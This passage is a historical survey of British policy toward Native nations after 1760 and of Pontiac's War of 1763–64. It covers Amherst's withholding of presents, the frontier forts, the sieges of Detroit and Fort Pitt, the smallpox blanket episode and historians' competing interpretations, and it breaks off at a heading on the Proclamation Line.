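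French and British officials had long wanted to cut gifts to Native nations. Louis XIV never managed it because the British were competing for his Native allies. The French surrender ended that competition and gave Amherst the chance to make the cut.

Amherst also had to save money, because Britain had spent about £5.5 million on its army in America during the war and ministers wanted to cut spending. Watson argues that this pressure influenced Amherst's policy but did not dictate it, since nobody in London told him to save money by changing how Native people lived. The need to save money does not explain the policy well by itself, since even a generous budget for presents would have cost much less than a frontier war.

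Amherst expected trade both to replace presents and to make Native men industrious through regular hunting. He thought that while their minds were on business they would not "have leisure to hatch mischief". Watson counts him among the many educated Britons of the time who believed that commerce improved a people's character. Monckton gave the plan its public form in April 1761, when he told Croghan that Britain had opened a free and advantageous trade and would relieve unavoidable hardship, but that Native people "must not think we are to maintain them in Idleness".

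Before his troops set out for the west, Amherst sent the colonial governors a circular inviting traders to follow them, but few honest traders went. Goods were scarce in the first years, and Watson describes traders who brought poor stock and charged inflated prices. Hunters who brought in skins, as Amherst asked, could still go home without the things they needed. Amherst had cut the presents before there was a working trade to replace them.

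Rum made this worse. Amherst blamed it for idleness and for fights around the forts, and banned all sales of it to Native customers. He briefly considered offering them spruce beer, the weak drink his soldiers got, but never did. Officers could seize rum that passed through their gates, but traders went around the posts through the woods and sold it in the villages. Some set up at Toronto. Late in 1762 officers complained that Native people were arriving at the posts naked, having sold everything they owned for liquor at Toronto. A detachment sent to stop the trade there brought back one trader and another trader's servant.

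### Medals and captives

Amherst made an exception to reward the warriors who had stayed with him all the way to Montreal, but not those who had gone home early. He did not trust Native visitors to tell his officers the truth about whether they had stayed, partly because a captive colonial soldier had seen warriors allied to France collect provisions at two British forts by posing as friends. So he asked Johnson for an exact list. In May 1761 the army issued 182 medals and ordered officers at the posts to show the holders every favour they could. Amherst had wanted the posts to keep out anyone without a medal. Farrell mentions only 50 silver medals, which Amherst recommended for chiefs, so the scheme may have grown.

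A medal went to one man for his part in one campaign, and he could not share it among his followers as leaders did with presents. A leader who came back from a fort with nothing had lost both goods and a means of holding his village together. In April 1763 Captain Simeon Ecuyer, then in charge at Fort Pitt, described a visiting party of Shawnees as beggars and resolved to receive them coldly. He reported afterwards that they had left very dissatisfied, although he thought he had perhaps done too much for them.

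By then Amherst was also withholding presents as a punishment. In July 1762 he told Bouquet to give the Ohio nations none until they returned the colonists they had captured during the war. Native families had adopted many of these people, some of whom had married and had children, and no village leader had the power to take them away. The Shawnees had told Croghan in late 1761 that they had freed everyone, but that only five wished to leave. Amherst pointed to the Cherokees, who, he said, had given up their remaining captives after the British restricted their trade. This gave him some reason to expect success, but unlike the Ohio nations, the Cherokees had just lost a war with Britain.

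### Courts martial

Amherst also claimed the right to try Native people by court martial. Because Britain and France had not yet made peace, he reasoned that military law covered Native people who committed crimes in and around his forts. Officers were to confine and try them "in the same manner as one of our own people". Mohawks, Britain's oldest allies in the Six Nations, took 26 pigs from Ticonderoga, a fort on Lake Champlain. In response, Amherst told the commander in January 1763 to lock up anyone guilty of such a crime until Amherst could order a trial.

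Amherst already held this view while the French were still fighting. In June 1760 he ordered a court martial for two Native men whom soldiers had caught trying to kidnap members of a garrison, and authorised the death penalty. The officer in charge was about to leave, so Amherst told him to carry out any execution quickly and let his successor blame him for it. The French defeat removed one risk of acting on this view, because an offended nation could no longer take its grievance to Onontio, who would have covered the dead with presents.

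In return Amherst promised protection. When someone beat and robbed a Native man near Ticonderoga in November 1761, John Ormsby, the senior officer there, sent five soldiers to look for the culprits. They found nobody, but Amherst approved, and wrote that he would give Native people all the protection they could expect "during their good behaviour". Amherst would judge that behaviour himself, and his terms treated Native people as subjects, a status the western nations had never accepted.

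### The forts

The army stayed in the Ohio country despite its wartime promises, partly because Britain and France remained at war until 1763. French troops might come back up the Mississippi, and diplomats in Europe might return Canada to France. Ministers did not trust the colonies to defend the new territory, since the colonies had failed to defend their existing territory. Ministers also hoped that garrisons would supervise traders and keep squatters off Native land. Johnson had pressed for a chain of forts since 1756, when he reported that several of the Six Nations wanted forts in their country. A year later he recommended forts as a way to deter Native attacks after the war.

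British officers mostly thought of the posts as French property that Britain had won. The nations that had let the French use the land in return for presents saw the British as occupying it without paying. Johnson understood this better than the army did. In July 1763, with a war already under way, he blamed it largely on neglect and on the lack of favours to the nations "for permitting us to Occupy the Several Out Posts".

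British garrisons also used more land than the French had, clearing woods and planting crops to feed themselves. In May 1763 an Onondaga speaker complained to Johnson that the garrison at Fort Brewerton, in Six Nations country, was clearing large fields, although Amherst had said the posts there would be temporary. More than 160 houses stood outside Fort Pitt by April 1761, and Native leaders asked whether the British meant to build "another Philadelphia on their Lands".

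Amherst added new forts to the French ones. He wanted one at Sandusky Bay, on the southern shore of Lake Erie, to connect Detroit with Fort Pitt. Nobody consulted the Wyandots who lived there, and they objected loudly. Farrell quotes Amherst's answer that he must and would have a fort there, "say what they will".

The garrisons that caused this alarm were weak. Watson counts 14 posts scattered over about 100,000 square miles, many with ten or twenty-five men. Fort Bedford, on the road to Fort Pitt, had six soldiers besides its officers until one deserted. Disease had killed 149 men at Niagara in 1759 and 1760. Amherst was also sending troops to attack French and Spanish islands in the Caribbean, which left one battalion to guard the whole route from Philadelphia to Michilimackinac. By November 1762 he was so short of men that he forbade an officer to send away any soldier fit for garrison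 duty.

Most of the forts were hastily built timber stockades. Floods in 1762 and 1763 nearly washed away three sides of Fort Pitt, the strongest British post in the Ohio country. Much of Watson's other evidence of rotten walls comes from 1764 and later, so the forts may have been in better repair before war broke out in 1763. But Native people living nearby could see how few men held them. Alexander Duncan, an officer on Lake Ontario, wrote in August 1762 that Native people "presume a good deal" on seeing the garrisons so weak.

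### How Amherst judged the danger

Amherst knew that his forces were stretched. In June 1762 he wrote that the Native nations "always have a plot in embryo" and that only fear of the British held them back. That month he also told another officer that they had "neither the means, or opportunity of hurting us". He expected hostility but, in the terms of the bargaining model, put Britain's losses from a war close to zero, so he saw no reason to make concessions to avoid one.

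Watson traces Amherst's view of presents to his experience. Amherst reached America after Braddock's defeat and had never faced a large Native force in battle. He took Louisbourg, the French fortress on Cape Breton, by a European-style siege. When France's Native allies let his boats pass on the way to Montreal, he credited the size of his army, not Johnson's diplomacy. In November 1760 he told the governor of South Carolina that the French had gone to "incredible expense" on presents for these allies, who deserted them as soon as the British approached. He concluded that loyalty had to be secured by force rather than presents.

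The Cherokee War, which ended in 1761, strengthened Amherst's contempt, and he wrote that summer that Native warriors "dare not face real Danger". On 18 August 1761, in a *Letter to Sir William Johnson*, he asked Johnson to tell the Six Nations that Amherst would "extirpate them root and branch" at their first hostilities. In the same letter he recommended caution in giving out ammunition.

Farrell partly defends Amherst, arguing that it is unfair to accuse him of ignoring the possibility of an attack, since he strengthened forts, secured the supply routes and told officers to stay on their guard. In Farrell's view, his mistake was to assume that these preparations would deter an attack. That seems right but incomplete, because deterrence required garrisons strong enough to frighten people, and Amherst did not have them. Farrell also points out that the preparations did harm, because with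 the French beaten, Native people could see no reason for more British forts except a coming war against them.

### The officers who gave presents anyway

The Michigan historian Charles Moore wrote in *The Gladwin Manuscripts* (1897) that during these years the English, with no French power left to fear, took less and less trouble to conciliate Native people. This is a fair description of Amherst, but it fits many of his post commanders badly.

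Lieutenant James Gorrell received Amherst's orders on presents before taking command of a small post at Green Bay, off Lake Michigan. He wrote in his journal that the orders made him uneasy because he could not keep so many people "in temper without giving them something". He handed out powder, lead, blankets and shirts. Johnson had promised him wampum for councils, but none arrived, so Gorrell borrowed some from Native women and fellow officers and made six belts, one for each nation he expected. Watson notes that Gorrell had no trouble with Native visitors during the period his journal covers, October 1761 to June 1763, though it is hard to say how much of that was due to the presents.

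Some garrisons depended on Native hunters for food. Major Henry Gladwin, who took over at Detroit in August 1762, told Amherst that Ouiatenon got almost all its meat from its Native neighbours and that the commander might otherwise have had to abandon the post. Ensign Robert Holmes, at the Miami post on the Maumee, reported that hunters brought in too little meat for his men and constantly pressed him for presents. Walters, whose question about ammunition Amherst had answered in 1760, wrote from Niagara in April 1762 that if the British gave nothing, Native people would easily believe the British meant them harm.

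Fear could make officers lenient. In 1761 soldiers from Fort Le Boeuf, south of Lake Erie, came upon some Native men stealing the garrison's horses. The two sides exchanged shots, the soldiers ran back inside, and the Native men fired on the fort. When the shooting stopped, the commander, Townsend Guy, invited the men in, gave them a drink, told them not to steal horses and let them go.

These officers had no French rivals to outbid in 1761 and 1762. They gave presents because the Native people around them could starve them out or kill them, which suggests that Native people's ability to do harm could still win concessions without a second empire. The French still influenced the officers' thinking, however. Gorrell and others thought they had to give because the French had accustomed Native people to large presents. Campbell wanted the Crown to keep spending "till ye fate of the Country is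 known", presumably because a peace treaty might still bring the French back.

An officer who disobeyed risked his own money, because post commanders bought presents themselves and then sent their accounts to Amherst, who sometimes refused to repay them. In August 1762 Gladwin warned the commanders under him that headquarters would not pay unnecessary expenses, but promised to tell Amherst that some "trifling presents" were necessary. Campbell asked Johnson to speak up for him so that his accounts would be approved. Watson thinks this risk explains why officers wrote about presents so grudgingly. The historian Gregory Evans Dowd reads the same letters as showing resentment at having to follow a Native form of diplomacy. The two readings are compatible, since an officer could resent the custom and also worry about paying for it.

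Senior officers tried to change Amherst's mind. In June 1762 Campbell proposed a fixed yearly sum for presents, and in January 1763 Bouquet made a similar suggestion. Bouquet explained that warriors on their way to fight nations in the south had customarily received powder, lead and knives at Fort Pitt, and that they had taken to stealing horses and cattle since the British stopped supplying them. He argued that modest yearly presents would prevent this. Amherst refused to give warriors anything "by way of Bribes". He allowed Bouquet to help the old and the infirm out of charity, but not people able to hunt.

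Johnson argued that it was unwise to suddenly stop giving presents to people used to receiving many. Amherst suspected that the Indian Department exaggerated the danger to make itself important, and the suspicion had some basis, since Johnson had once padded his accounts. According to Farrell, Johnson and his agents saw presents as a way to draw trade into the forts, where officers could watch for secret stocks of arms, and were ready to turn the nations against one another if necessary. Amherst rejected this last idea as inhumane and likely to drag Britain into the quarrels.

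Croghan gave the clearest warning in March 1763, when he wrote to Bouquet that the Ohio nations were troubled by the lack of presents and by the news that France had ceded their country, and that if pressed too hard they would not stop to consider the consequences of a war. Amherst replied in May that their feelings about the French cession were of "little consequence", because peace was in their interest.

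Dissent in the army had limits. Ecuyer disliked giving presents, and Duncan would not let Native visitors make long speeches at Fort Ontario, which was a serious insult in council diplomacy. Soldiers of the 44th Regiment had a reputation for beating Native people, and the garrison at Venango, in the Ohio country, killed five. Other commanders flogged soldiers who robbed Native visitors. But Watson finds no officer who objected to the occupation itself. Even the most generous officers thought Native people would accept the forts if the British treated them well, and blamed French traders and priests when Native people did not accept them.

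### The royal instructions of December 1761

While Amherst was cutting presents, London was restricting the colonists' access to Native land. In 1760 the Board of Trade had allowed New York to settle land near the Great Lakes and on its frontiers only where this did not interfere with the claims of Britain's Native allies. In December 1761 the Crown went further and forbade the governors to grant any land that Native people occupied or had "at any time" claimed. The governors had to send applications for such grants to London. They also had to publish the rule so that settlers and Native people would know that the government meant to uphold the nations' "just Rights".

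Ministers were not relaxing these restrictions by 1761, which suggests that Britain had not been generous only because of France. Watson attributes the new rule to the Seven Years' War, which had convinced the government that Native nations were a power to respect. The fear of another frontier war was enough to justify the rule. France also mattered, though, because the two empires had yet to make peace and ministers still wanted to keep Native nations from helping a French return.

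Cost probably helps explain why the two policies moved in opposite directions. Presents took money from a Treasury in debt. A ban on land grants cost the Crown little, and colonial speculators and settlers bore most of the loss. Ministers could therefore protect Native land while saving money, and they seem to have accepted Amherst's cuts without difficulty.

In October 1761 Bouquet, an army officer in the west, ordered his men to seize hunters and squatters on Native land and send them to Fort Pitt for trial. Watson notes that Bouquet was involved in land speculation in the area, so he had a private reason to keep squatters off it.

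In 1761 a group of officers and fur merchants asked for 10,000 acres beside the Niagara portage to settle English farmers, who would supply food and help defend the route. Amherst endorsed the request, sent it to London, and told the group to start moving in families and livestock without waiting for approval. The Senecas denied that the British had any right to give the land away. Johnson asked Amherst to revoke the grant, but he refused. In January 1763 Lord Egremont, the secretary of state responsible for the colonies, reminded Amherst that the king had promised the nations "strict justice" and protection from encroachment on their lands. London annulled the grant, but left soldiers at Niagara to guard the portage and did not order the army to give up any of its western posts.

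## Pontiac's War, 1763–1764

Native nations west of the Appalachians could no longer threaten to join a French army, but they could still burn forts and drive settlers off the frontier, as they had done in the 1750s. Some Senecas began calling for a war against the British in 1761, within a year of the French surrender at Montreal. The fighting started at Detroit in May 1763 under Pontiac, an Odawa war leader. By late June, warriors from about a dozen nations had captured eight British posts and were besieging Detroit and Fort Pitt. They wanted to drive out the British, and many also wanted the French to return.

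### The war belts

The first calls for war came from Senecas who had settled in the Ohio country, whom the British also called Mingos. Two of their leaders, Guyasuta and Tahaiadoris, objected to the British forts surrounding them. In 1761 they and their allies sent war belts (wampum belts used to invite other nations to join a war) to villages on the Ohio and the Great Lakes. In June people at Detroit told Captain Campbell about the plan. The informants may not have trusted the Senecas, since Six Nations warriors had helped Britain take Fort Niagara only two years before.

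Johnson called a large council at Detroit that September. According to the Dictionary of Canadian Biography's *Pontiac*, just before he arrived he received a letter from Amherst forbidding him to buy good conduct with presents. Johnson kept the letter secret and gave out presents anyway. The council produced a shaky peace, but the people who agreed to it only found out what Amherst intended over the following months. By the spring of 1762, hunters around Detroit were seriously short of powder and lead.

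War belts kept circulating. In the summer of 1762, Odawa, Ojibwe, Potawatomi and Wyandot leaders met secretly at Detroit with chiefs from Lake Superior and two Canadians. Watson describes a Native informant at Detroit who feared his neighbours so much that he asked British officers to throw him out of the fort "as a troublesome fellow" whenever they saw him inside with other Native people. In November, the British agent Alexander McKee recorded that Delawares were sending belts to the Senecas, Shawnees, Odawas, Ojibwes and Potawatomis.

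*The Lenape Origins of an Independent America* (Conn 2020) quotes a letter that Croghan wrote to Bouquet in December about the mood in the Ohio country. Delawares had told Croghan that they never meant to fight the English, but that it was "full time to prepare to Defend themselves". They reasoned that the British would sell them enough powder to hunt with unless Britain was planning an attack. Amherst had restricted powder to make a war impossible, but the restriction convinced people that one was coming. It may also have given them a reason to fight soon, before their supplies ran lower.

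### Neolin

A Delaware prophet named Neolin gave the discontent a religious form. His visions began in about 1760, and his teaching spread from village to village until it reached Pontiac. The fullest version of his teaching is in an anonymous French journal of the war, probably by Robert Navarre, a notary at Detroit. According to American Journeys, the manuscript vanished after its publication in 1854 and turned up in 1905 on the floor of an abandoned house.

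Empire and American Religion's *Journal of Pontiac's Conspiracy* (2026) reprints, in English, the story of a Delaware man who walks for days to find the Master of Life, the creator. The Master of Life tells him that he made the land for Native people alone, and that they have offended him by drinking heavily, fighting one another and taking more than one wife. To punish them, he has driven the game deep into the forest, so that they depend on Europeans for food and shelter. If they reform, he will send the animals back. He says they once lived by the bow and arrow and did not need guns or powder. They must drive out "those dogs clothed in red", meaning the British soldiers, but they may let the French stay, because he loves them.

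Historians disagree about how much of this Neolin himself taught. In Watson's account, he wanted to end all contact with Europeans, while Pontiac wanted the French father restored. Conn describes a programme of gradually giving up trade and relearning the bow. Drake (2003), reviewing Dowd's *War under Heaven*, reports Dowd's view that Neolin was more practical, accepting moderate drinking and writing and distinguishing the French from the British. The journal supports Dowd, since its Master of Life permits one or two drinks a day and hands over a written prayer. But the story reached the journal's author through Pontiac, who needed French help, and the author was himself French. Either of them could have added the exemption for the French.

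Amherst was counting on the nations' need for European goods, while Neolin told his followers to stop wanting them. But replacing guns with bows would have taken years, and in 1763 the warriors fought with muskets and limited powder.

### News of the cession

The terms of peace between Britain and France reached the western posts early in 1763. The French king had ceded all the land east of the Mississippi except New Orleans, including land that its inhabitants had never given him. James Kenny, a diarist at Fort Pitt, noticed that Native people there had stopped their usual singing and dancing. Gladwin suggested giving out rum and medals to cheer people up. In February the Shawnees told Croghan that the English "would soon be too great a People in this Country". They had planned to hand over their remaining captives, but now decided to keep them as hostages against a British attack.

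Watson argues that the nations chose war only when this news ended their hope that the British might leave peacefully. Conn points out that the Delawares were already sending war belts in November, before the final treaty. Both claims can be true if the belts were preparations. Between 1760 and 1763, French diplomats might still have recovered Canada at the peace talks, so a nation that fought would have risked its people for something it might get without fighting. This would help explain why belts circulated for two years without starting a war, and why war began within months of the news.

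Senecas sent out another belt that winter, which passed secretly through the Delawares and Shawnees. In March 1763 it reached the Miamis, where Ensign Holmes, the post commander, intercepted it. Fighting broke out at Detroit instead.

### The siege of Detroit

On 27 April about 460 warriors met on the Ecorse River, a few miles south-west of the fort and out of sight of British boats. Pontiac told them Neolin's story. At a second council, he made more ordinary complaints. The English sold goods for twice the French price, he said, and their blankets wore out almost at once. They gave no credit when hunters set out for their winter camps. When he told the commander that some of his people had died, the commander laughed instead of mourning with them as the French did. Pontiac also thought the British could be beaten because they were "few in numbers."

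A history from the Supreme Court of Ohio puts Gladwin's force at Detroit at fewer than 150 men. Pontiac had sent belts to the Ojibwes of Saginaw Bay, the Odawas near Michilimackinac and the Mississaugas of the Thames River, but he did not wait for their answers. On 7 May 1763 he entered the fort with about 300 men, who had weapons hidden under their clothes. Someone, possibly a Wyandot woman who was Gladwin's mistress, had warned Gladwin. The whole garrison was armed and ready, and Pontiac did not give the signal to attack. He returned two days later with 65 canoes, found the gates shut, and began a siege that lasted until the end of October.

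Pontiac first tried to get the fort by negotiation. On 10 May he invited two British officers to discuss a truce at a Canadian's house and took both prisoner. One of them, Campbell, had warned for two years that Amherst's policy would cause trouble. He died before the war ended. Gladwin refused to surrender. Late in May a party of Odawas surprised Lieutenant Abraham Cuyler at Point Pelee, on Lake Erie, and captured 46 of the 96 men he was bringing from Niagara with 139 barrels of provisions.

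By June 1763 around 870 warriors were besieging Detroit. They outnumbered Major Henry Gladwin's garrison several times over but never stormed the walls. Their small villages could not replace the men they would lose in a massed assault, so Pontiac tried to starve the fort out, but he could not stop the two armed ships that brought it food and ammunition across Lake Erie.

Pontiac's coalition began to break up in July. Kinonchamek, the son of an Ojibwe leader, reproached him for breaking the rules of war after some Odawas tortured prisoners. The Potawatomis and one band of Wyandots left the siege after Cuyler reached the fort with the text of the peace treaty. Pontiac won one more battle. Captain James Dalyell, Amherst's aide, arrived on 29 July with 260 soldiers. Within three days, against Gladwin's advice, he led 247 men out at night to surprise Pontiac's camp. Canadians had warned the Odawas,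 who attacked the column at a bridge and killed Dalyell and about 20 others.

### The captured posts

While Gladwin held out, most of the other western posts fell. Accounts differ by a day or two on some of the dates below.

| Post | Date in 1763 | Attackers | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandusky | 16 May | Wyandots | They came in for a council, seized the commander and killed 15 soldiers |
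| St Joseph | 25 May | Potawatomis | They asked to visit relatives, then killed most of the 15 men |
| Miami | 27 May | Miamis | They killed the commander outside, and his men surrendered |
| Ouiatenon | 1 June | Weas, Kickapoos, Mascoutens | They captured 20 men without killing any |
| Michilimackinac | 2 or 4 June | Ojibwes | They rushed the gate during a ball game and killed about 15 of 35 men |
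| Venango | about 16 June | Senecas | They entered as friends and killed the whole garrison |
| Le Boeuf | 18 June | Probably Senecas | Most of the 12 men escaped to Fort Pitt |
| Presque Isle | 21 June | Odawas, Ojibwes, Wyandots, Senecas | The garrison surrendered after two days |

Historians sometimes count nine lost posts instead of eight. The ninth is probably the small fort at Green Bay, which Lieutenant Gorrell abandoned without being attacked after Michilimackinac fell. Warriors captured the other eight.

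At Sandusky the Wyandots burned the fort that Amherst had built over their objections. At Venango the Senecas kept the commander alive to write down their grievances, then burned him to death. Holmes left the Miami post because a Native woman he knew told him someone was ill and needed bleeding.

Watson points out that such tricks worked only because Native people regularly visited the forts. Soldiers at Michilimackinac had watched ball games before, and the women who carried in weapons under their blankets attracted no notice. Amherst had not known that his officers were on such good terms with their neighbours, and called their trust a "most unaccountable Infatuation". Good relations with a garrison did not prevent an attack, though they may have made it milder. The warriors who took Ouiatenon, where local hunters had kept the soldiers fed, apologised to the commander and told him that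 other nations had obliged them to attack.

### Fort Pitt and the smallpox blankets

Delawares and others attacked Fort Pitt on 22 June. About 550 people had crowded inside, more than 200 of them women and children, and some had smallpox. Two days later, Delaware leaders met Captain Ecuyer, the commander, and demanded that he leave. He refused, and his officers gave the Delawares two blankets and a handkerchief from the smallpox hospital. William Trent, the militia commander, wrote in his journal, "I hope it will have the desired effect." Trent billed the army for the items, stating that they were meant to spread smallpox, and Ecuyer approved the expense.

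Ecuyer's officers did this on their own, without orders from Amherst. About a week later, Amherst wrote to Bouquet suggesting that they spread smallpox, and on 16 July he endorsed Bouquet's plan to use blankets.

Nobody can show that the blankets infected anyone. The historian Elizabeth Fenn thinks the circumstantial evidence suggests that they did. Philip Ranlet, who calls the scheme a failure, found that the leaders who handled the blankets were in good health a month later. Michael McConnell argues that smallpox was already present among the Ohio nations. Watson says that the virus survives poorly in summer heat, and that people were more likely to catch it from the garrisons than from the blankets. Whatever its source, smallpox weakened the Ohio nations' resistance. A Delaware named Killbuck reported that the Shawnees alone had lost at least 150 people to it in 1764.

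Bouquet left Carlisle, in central Pennsylvania, on 18 July with about 460 soldiers to relieve Fort Pitt. On 5 August Delawares, Shawnees and others who had left the siege attacked him near Bushy Run, 26 miles short of the fort. They kept his men surrounded overnight on a hill without water. The next day Bouquet faked a retreat, and when the warriors rushed forward his troops attacked their flank. A newspaper report of 20 October, in the Georgia Historic Newspapers collection, listed 40 British privates and three officers killed, with 60 privates wounded. Bouquet reached the fort on 10 August.

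Watson calls the march the turning point of the war, since the British could hardly have stayed in the Ohio country if Bouquet had lost. But the march did not give them control of the country, and Bouquet had lost too many men to go on to Detroit. On 14 September at least 300 Senecas, Odawas and Ojibwes ambushed a supply train at Devil's Hole, on the Niagara portage, and then two companies that came to rescue it. They killed more than 70 soldiers and wagon drivers, the heaviest British loss in any action of the war. The attack disrupted the supply route to Detroit, and it happened on the same portage where Amherst had tried to settle farmers against the Senecas' wishes.

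### The appeals to France

Pontiac flew a French flag in his village and claimed that the last French commander of Detroit had sent him a war belt. On 18 May he made the French settlers write for help to Pierre-Joseph Neyon de Villiers, who commanded Fort de Chartres in the Illinois country. The settlers obeyed but added a note explaining that they had no choice.

Pontiac was trying to use the nations' ability to do harm to regain France as an alternative to Britain. If warriors could reopen the war and hold the lakes for a season, the French king might decide it was worth returning. Lincoln Park Historical Society's *Pontiac Fact Sheet* suggests that Pontiac did not yet know the terms of the treaty. He may not have known the details, but in February Gladwin was already describing how people at Detroit took the news. More likely, Pontiac heard the news and did not believe it, or thought that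 a successful war could change the settlement. Gage also took the possibility of a French return seriously. In December 1763 he told Johnson that if a French fleet had come up the St Lawrence, few nations would have stayed out of the war.

Nearly 2,000 French people lived around Detroit, and Pontiac needed their support, but they were divided. Perhaps 300 young men eventually agreed to follow him, while others formed a company to reinforce the British garrison. Most wanted to stay neutral and complained that his warriors were plundering their farms. On 25 July a messenger returned from Fort de Chartres with news that Neyon would send no troops.

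British officers generally believed that French traders and priests had started the war. Historians have found no evidence that French officials encouraged it. France had made peace with Britain and had nothing to gain from the war, and the officials' letters show them trying to stop it. The governor of Louisiana promised his minister to do all he could to prevent an uprising. Charles-Philippe Aubry, who commanded the troops at New Orleans, thought France should abandon Fort de Chartres because that was the only way to end the nations' efforts.

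On 29 October another messenger brought letters from Neyon that confirmed the peace and urged the nations to stop fighting. Pontiac wrote to Gladwin two days later: "the word that my father has sent to make peace I accept." He presented the end of the siege as obedience to the French father, without admitting defeat by the British. The letters probably determined when he ended it, but the siege was already failing because most of his Odawa and Ojibwe followers had left that month for their winter hunting grounds. Afterwards the Canadians agreed to sell Gladwin 8,000 pounds of wheat, which his garrison badly needed.

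Pontiac kept seeking French help. In April 1764 he went to Fort de Chartres and asked Neyon for soldiers. Neyon replied that the French and the English were now brothers. Charlot Kaské, a Shawnee war leader, travelled on to New Orleans that winter on behalf of more than 40 villages, and the French refused him too.

### The dead

About 400 British soldiers died in the fighting, and perhaps 50 more were captured and tortured to death. Civilian losses are much less certain. Croghan estimated that 2,000 settlers had been killed or captured, and later writers sometimes misreported this as 2,000 killed. Dowd dismisses even the original estimate as a wild guess, because Croghan made it in London, where he could not check it. A lower modern estimate is about 450 civilians killed. Captives are unlikely to account for the whole difference between the two estimates, since the British recovered only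 a little over 200 from the Ohio nations in late 1764, and some of those had been captured during the Seven Years' War. Around 4,000 settlers fled their homes in Pennsylvania and Virginia.

At least 200 Native warriors died in battle, but nobody counted the Native people who died of hunger or disease, or the civilians killed by colonists. In December 1763 the Paxton Boys, a vigilante group from the Pennsylvania frontier, murdered 20 Susquehannocks who had lived peacefully near Lancaster for years. Fourteen of them were in a public workhouse, where officials had put them for their protection. The next year Pennsylvania offered bounties for the scalps of enemy Native people over the age of ten, including women.

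### Amherst's recall and the expeditions of 1764

Amherst commanded about 8,000 troops in North America but had stationed only about 500 of them in the region where the war broke out. He attributed the attacks to "Ingratitude" for British leniency, told Bouquet he wished to hear of no prisoners, and refused Johnson's offers of help from friendly nations. The government called him home in August 1763, and the Board of Trade blamed him for the uprising. According to Moore, Amherst handed command to General Thomas Gage on 17 November. By then Amherst had conceded in his instructions that the regiment he intended for Detroit could not arrive that season.

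Gage kept Amherst's plan to send two columns west but had a different aim. Amherst had wanted to "put it out of the power" of the nations ever to fight again. Gage knew the army was too weak to destroy their capacity to harm, so he wanted to frighten them enough that they would see no advantage in another war, and then to negotiate. In the terms of the bargaining model, he was trying to lower what they expected to gain by fighting. He was especially afraid of making concessions too early, since the nations might conclude that attacking the British was a good way to get them.

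The British took nearly a year to assemble the men. According to Watson, Colonel John Bradstreet had about 2,300, including 300 Canadians, but in other accounts he set out across Lake Erie in August 1764 with only about 1,200 soldiers and a large body of Native allies. Gage wanted the Canadians to "be the first to draw blood", so that the nations would stop thinking of the French as friends, but the Canadians had little effect. On 12 August Bradstreet met envoys from the Ohio nations at Presque Isle and made a peace he had no authority to make. Gage rejected it, partly because raids on Pennsylvania and Virginia continued. Bradstreet went on to Detroit, where he reinforced the garrison.

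Bouquet marched from Fort Pitt on 3 October with about 1,150 men. He passed through deserted Delaware towns and camped on the Muskingum River, close enough to destroy the towns that were still inhabited. With their crops in danger, winter coming, and many people sick, the Ohio nations agreed to talk, and Bouquet never had to fight. In December Gage declared the war over, though no British troops had yet reached the Illinois country.

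The historian Fred Anderson argues that these expeditions prolonged the war by more than a year because they were meant to punish rather than to make peace. This seems right for the nations at Detroit, which had asked for peace in October 1763. It is less clear for the Ohio country, where war parties killed more than 100 settlers in Virginia alone in the spring and summer of 1764. Gage told Johnson that there would have been no peace without Bouquet's march.

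### Why neither side could win

The nations could capture small posts by surprise but not large ones that were ready for them, and they were running out of gunpowder. Britain stopped all trade when the war began. Gage posted watches on the rivers and ordered the commander at Mobile to stop French supplies going up the Mississippi, but didn't tell him how to do this while respecting France's right to use the river. Some powder still got through, and McKee heard of at least three French deliveries to the Shawnees. In 1765 Lieutenant Alexander Fraser reported from the Illinois country that the nations there had been close to accepting British terms, because they were short of everything, until a convoy arrived from New Orleans. French traders thus kept the war going for a time after France had left it. But they could not supply cannon or an army, and warriors who used their powder for fighting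 had less for the winter hunt.

The British had plenty of powder but could not easily move men and food over such distances. A column that reached a Native town could burn it but could not stay to hold the country, and Gage expected his troops to scatter to isolated posts as soon as the campaign ended. *A Redesigned Pontiac for the Twenty-First Century*, Shannon's review of Dowd's book, is another review that reports Dowd's conclusion that Britain gave up on the war more than it ended it. Most historians now treat the result as a stalemate.

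### How much Pontiac controlled

In *The Conspiracy of Pontiac* (1851), Francis Parkman described the attacks as Pontiac's single plan, and this remained the standard account for nearly a century. British officers had thought much the same. Amherst called Pontiac the "Chief Ringleader" and offered £100, then £200, to any soldier at Detroit who killed him. Watson suspects that these officers needed a ringleader because they did not understand that Native leaders had to persuade their followers. Francis Jennings went to the other extreme in 1988, calling Pontiac "only a local Odawa war chief" in a resistance of many nations.

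The timing of the attacks counts against Parkman. If Pontiac had planned simultaneous attacks, the Ohio nations would not have waited nearly a month after he began at Detroit. The first posts to fall were mostly in the west, where news and messengers from Detroit could arrive quickly, and he never directly commanded anyone but the besiegers there. But the speed of the war's spread also counts against Jennings. Richard Middleton argued in 2007 that the Senecas had originated the plan and that Pontiac took it up by February 1763, then used war belts to draw in nations from Lake Michigan to the Allegheny. The apology at Ouiatenon supports Middleton, since Pontiac's messengers had persuaded the attackers there. Dowd, as quoted by Drake, takes a middle position: Pontiac "may not have commanded many obedient men", but he commanded much respect. This fits the evidence best, because two years of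 belts had prepared many villages for war, and Pontiac's attack persuaded them that it had begun.

### Land, status and the army

Dowd also challenged the older view that the war was mainly about land. He argues that most of the nations that fought faced no immediate threat from settlers but feared a loss of status. British officers demanded obedience from people who considered themselves allies, and treated their customs with contempt. Pontiac's complaints at the second council support his argument, since none of them was about farms.

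Conn argues that land was a cause of the war among the Delawares. Settlers had followed Forbes's road west after 1758, and others from Connecticut were moving into the Wyoming Valley, in north-eastern Pennsylvania, where Delawares had been promised a home. In April 1763 the Delaware leader Teedyuscung died there in a house fire that many historians blame on agents of the Connecticut company. The fire came too late to explain the belts of the previous November, but the settlers had been arriving since 1759, and in the autumn of 1762 the governor of Pennsylvania warned Johnson that the settlers could cause a war. Land therefore explains the Delawares' part in the war much better than it explains the part of the Odawas or Ojibwes, who had lost no land to the British.

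The unpaid British occupation of the forts angered both groups, and Watson treats it as the main cause of the war.

Religion helped people with such different grievances fight together. Dowd also uses religion to argue that France was not behind the war, since Catholic Native communities, which had the closest ties to the French, mostly stayed out. Detroit was a partial exception. Pontiac intimidated about 60 warriors from a Christian Wyandot band there into joining him, but they were among the first to seek terms with Gladwin.

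Gage offered the government an explanation for the war on 7 January 1764. He wrote that after the peace the nations "saw us the sole Masters of the Country, the Balance of Power broke". Two empires had once courted them with presents and given them two markets, and now they depended on one empire. Gage was guessing at their motives and had never sat in their councils. But eight months earlier, at Detroit, Pontiac had also compared British prices, credit and manners with those of the French.

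## The Proclamation Line of October 1763

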